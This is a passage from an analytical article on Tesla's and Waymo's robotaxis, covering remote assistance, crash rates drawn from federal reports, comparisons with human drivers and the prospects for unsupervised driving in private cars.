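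Waymo gave the senator a similar account. Its agents respond to requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and a car can reject their suggestions or delay acting on them. In one example from Waymo's reply, a car waited to take a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo has also built a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

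Tesla's operators can do more. They can nudge a car a short distance forward or back, change its route and, as a last resort, drive it. In its reply to Markey, Tesla says they can take control only at 2 mph or less and can't drive faster than 10 mph. They wait for requests and can't connect to a car whenever they like. So nobody at either company has the job of watching a moving car and preventing a crash, and both services count as unsupervised in the sense used here.

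### How often the cars need help

In November 2023 Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote on the forum Hacker News that staff were remotely assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo called the number confidential and argued that it doesn't matter for judging the system, because its cars resolve most requests for help themselves before an agent answers. Tesla didn't answer the question in its published reply.

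Waymo's staffing limits how much remote help its cars can get. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars that drove more than four million miles a week. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or about 10.6 seconds of an agent's time per mile. At an average of 15 mph, a mile takes 240 seconds, so agents could have been helping for at most about 4% of the driving time. If each request took an agent 30 seconds, the cars could have received help at most about once every three miles.

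The true figure must be lower, since agents also spend time waiting, and some of the 70 deal with collisions and the police. But the upper limit is no lower than the share Vogt gave for Cruise, so Waymo's staffing alone doesn't show that its cars need less help than Cruise's did. Waymo says its cars' requests per mile have fallen materially over time, but it hasn't published the numbers.

The reasons cars request remote help can change quickly. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and going around obstacles. These figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show that Motional's cars request help less often.

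### Has the human only moved elsewhere?

Markey's office argues that cars which often need remote guidance still rely heavily on humans, undermining the companies' claims of autonomy. Whether that is fair depends on what the humans do. A driver supervising FSD has to notice an error that the car hasn't detected and correct it within a second or two. A remote agent responds only after the car detects a problem and requests help. Waymo says its agents take seconds to reply, and a car going 30 mph covers 44 feet every second, so an agent couldn't prevent most collisions.

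Remote help therefore makes a difference only to failures that the car detects in time to stop safely. If *q* is the share of failures it detects in this way, the distance between dangerous failures becomes

*M*_dangerous = *M* / (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.9, nine failures in ten become delays, and dangerous ones are ten times as far apart.

For the failures that the tracker calls critical, *q* is probably small. The driver took over because the car was about to run a light or hit something, and a car that had detected the problem would usually have been braking already. In many non-critical takeovers, the car could have waited for help, for example when it was stuck behind a delivery van. On v14.3, drivers disengaged on 35.5% of drives, but only 1% of drives had a critical disengagement. Remote helpers could deal with many of the non-critical cases but very few of the critical ones, so they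 help a company run a service more than they close the safety gap.

A company can raise *q* by making its cars stop whenever they are unsure. Tesla has less reason to do this in a supervised car, because the driver can take over and would find the stops annoying. The same software might therefore go farther between dangerous failures in a robotaxi than the tracker indicates, but with more delays. Some of the stops are also risky, since a car stopped in a live lane can block an ambulance or be hit from behind.

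Markey's report also notes that several companies' cars pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, and treats this as a sign of dependence. It does show that the service depends on remote staff. But if a car can reach a safe place by itself, losing contact leads to a stop rather than a crash, which suggests that its safety doesn't depend on them.

The objection is stronger when the remote helper gives bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's cars are supposed to reject unsafe suggestions, but this one didn't, and there was no supervising driver to correct the agent's error.

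Remote driving carries a more direct risk. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, describes five crashes in which a Tesla operator was driving:

- In Austin in July 2025, an operator took over for a car that wouldn't proceed and drove it over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- Another operator crashed a car in Austin in January 2026 after taking over to help with navigation.
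- In Houston in May 2026, a car hit a tree stump.
- In Dallas in August, an operator tried to move a car out from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and touched the SUV at 0.4 mph.
- In Austin the same month, a car hit a dumpster in an alley at about 1 mph.

Tesla's crash reports can't show how risky remote takeovers are, because they leave out the takeovers that ended safely. Lambert writes that every takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but that would be true however safe takeovers were. A comparison with other companies is more informative. Motorhead found no remote operator driving in any of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. In four of Tesla's five cases, the car had already stopped or couldn't go on, so the software's failure had only caused a delay until a remote operator took over and caused the crash. Damage at such low speeds is usually slight.

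### Tesla's robotaxis so far

By early 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had been in 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, mostly with a safety monitor aboard. Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22. The cars had driven a million miles without them by early September and nearly 2 million by the end of that month.

The newsletter Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but the fleet's mileage grew faster. Going by Tesla's announcements, the driverless cars had nine crashes in somewhat under 500,000 miles up to the end of July, or about one every 50,000 miles, and 15 in about 1.5 million miles in August and September, or one every 100,000. Motorhead presents the rise in monthly crashes as a deterioration, which these figures don't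 support, though with so few crashes the improvement could still be luck.

The cars also went farther between crashes without monitors (about 80,000 miles) than with them (57,000). But the driverless miles came later, on newer software, and Tesla chose where to remove the monitors, so the difference doesn't show that the monitors were useless.

Many of these crashes would never appear in human statistics. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a federal report from Dallas in September 2026. According to the report, a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a rider later claimed to have sought medical care. The report lists this as a minor injury with hospitalization. It is probably the hospital case in Motorhead's count for August and September, which would help explain how Tesla could report no injuries for a period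 that includes it.

The newest figures are for the Cybercab, the car Tesla designed as a robotaxi. Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). We can't calculate a crash rate without their mileage, and some of the eight may already be among Motorhead's 24.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's record covers far more miles. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo's safety page compares its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The table converts the page's rates into miles per crash.

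| Kind of crash | Waymo, miles per crash | Human drivers, miles per crash | Reduction in rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1.5 million | 265,000 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 3.4 million | 620,000 | 82% |
| Airbag in the Waymo car | About 20 million | 940,000 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | About 90 million | 4.8 million | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Even at the upper end of the 95% interval, fewer than nine crashes, the reduction would be about 85%.

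The improvement varies by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The reduction in rear-end crashes was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind while it waits at a light, so further improvements to the software may not lower the total much.

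Peer-reviewed work supports the main result. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 11 types of crash over Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles and, according to Waymo's summary, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Those reductions have persisted over nearly five times that distance. The researchers work for Waymo, but anyone can check their counts against the federal reports.

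An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception. Waymo's own page reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, so the Austin result seems to depend on the measure or the period.

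Waymo's comparison has some weaknesses. It adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day, and human crash rates are higher late at night. The human figures also leave out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

Empty cars are another problem, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026, according to state data. If half of the miles everywhere were empty and every injury happened to someone inside a Waymo, the injury rate with a passenger aboard would be twice the published one, or 1.34 per million miles, still 64% below the human rate. The real effect must be much smaller, since many of the injured are pedestrians,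 cyclists or people in other cars.

### How comparable are the two fleets?

Tesla and Waymo report crashes to NHTSA under the same order, which covers many more minor events than police reports do. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing the two companies' reports with each other makes more sense than comparing them with police data.

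Tesla's 24 driverless crashes come to about 12 per million miles. Waymo had driven roughly 320 million miles without a driver by the end of September. If its driverless cars accounted for all 2,700 of the reports from Waymo and Zoox, its rate would be about 8 per million. Its true rate is lower because some of the reports involve Zoox's cars or cars with test drivers. By this rough measure, Tesla's robotaxis have at least 1.4 times as many reported crashes per mile as Waymo's.

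There is too little Tesla data to tell whether the two companies' injury crash rates differ. At Waymo's rate, Tesla would have had 1.3 injury crashes in 2 million miles, and it reported one. That count is also compatible with a rate four times as high as Waymo's.

### From robotaxis to private cars

Waymo's cars drive themselves in several large cities with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have there. This is strong evidence that unsupervised driving is achievable, but Waymo chose those cities, keeps staff on call and has crews service the cars. A privately owned car may have a dirty camera and a worn tire, and its owner may need it to drive on unpaved roads. Waymo's cities also get little or no snow, as do the Texas and Florida cities where Tesla's robotaxis drive without monitors.

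Roth argues that Tesla's approach will scale better. Waymo has to map each new city in advance, while Tesla trains one network on whatever roads its customers use. Tesla also sells about 1.8 million cars a year, while Waymo's whole fleet is about 3,000. If the software were reliable enough, Tesla could turn on unsupervised driving in a large number of cars with an update. But judging by Roth's own figures for each state, a network that can operate on every road isn't equally reliable on all of them.

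Remote help would also have to grow. At Waymo's February ratio of staff to miles, Tesla would need about 3,500 agents on duty at all times to cover the distance its customers were driving on FSD in spring 2026. Tesla could avoid most of this if owners took over from the driver's seat when the car needed help. But that requires an owner in the car who is awake, sober and licensed, so it wouldn't work for an empty car, such as one on its way to collect a child from school.

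In October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars in 2027. Musk had earlier pointed to the end of 2026. Tesla could keep that promise without closing the gap on every road, by allowing the feature only in certain states, on certain roads and in good weather. Outside those limits the owner would have to drive or supervise, and the car would need to stop safely if the owner didn't take over.

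If v15 is 25 times better than v14 in every state, it would go about 63,000 miles between critical interventions in Texas, more than Roth's target of 48,000. If one in ten of those interventions prevented a crash, v15 would go about 630,000 miles between crashes without a driver intervening. In California it would still fall well short of Roth's target, and in Oregon it would go only about 2,000 miles between critical interventions, roughly the average for cars on v14 now.
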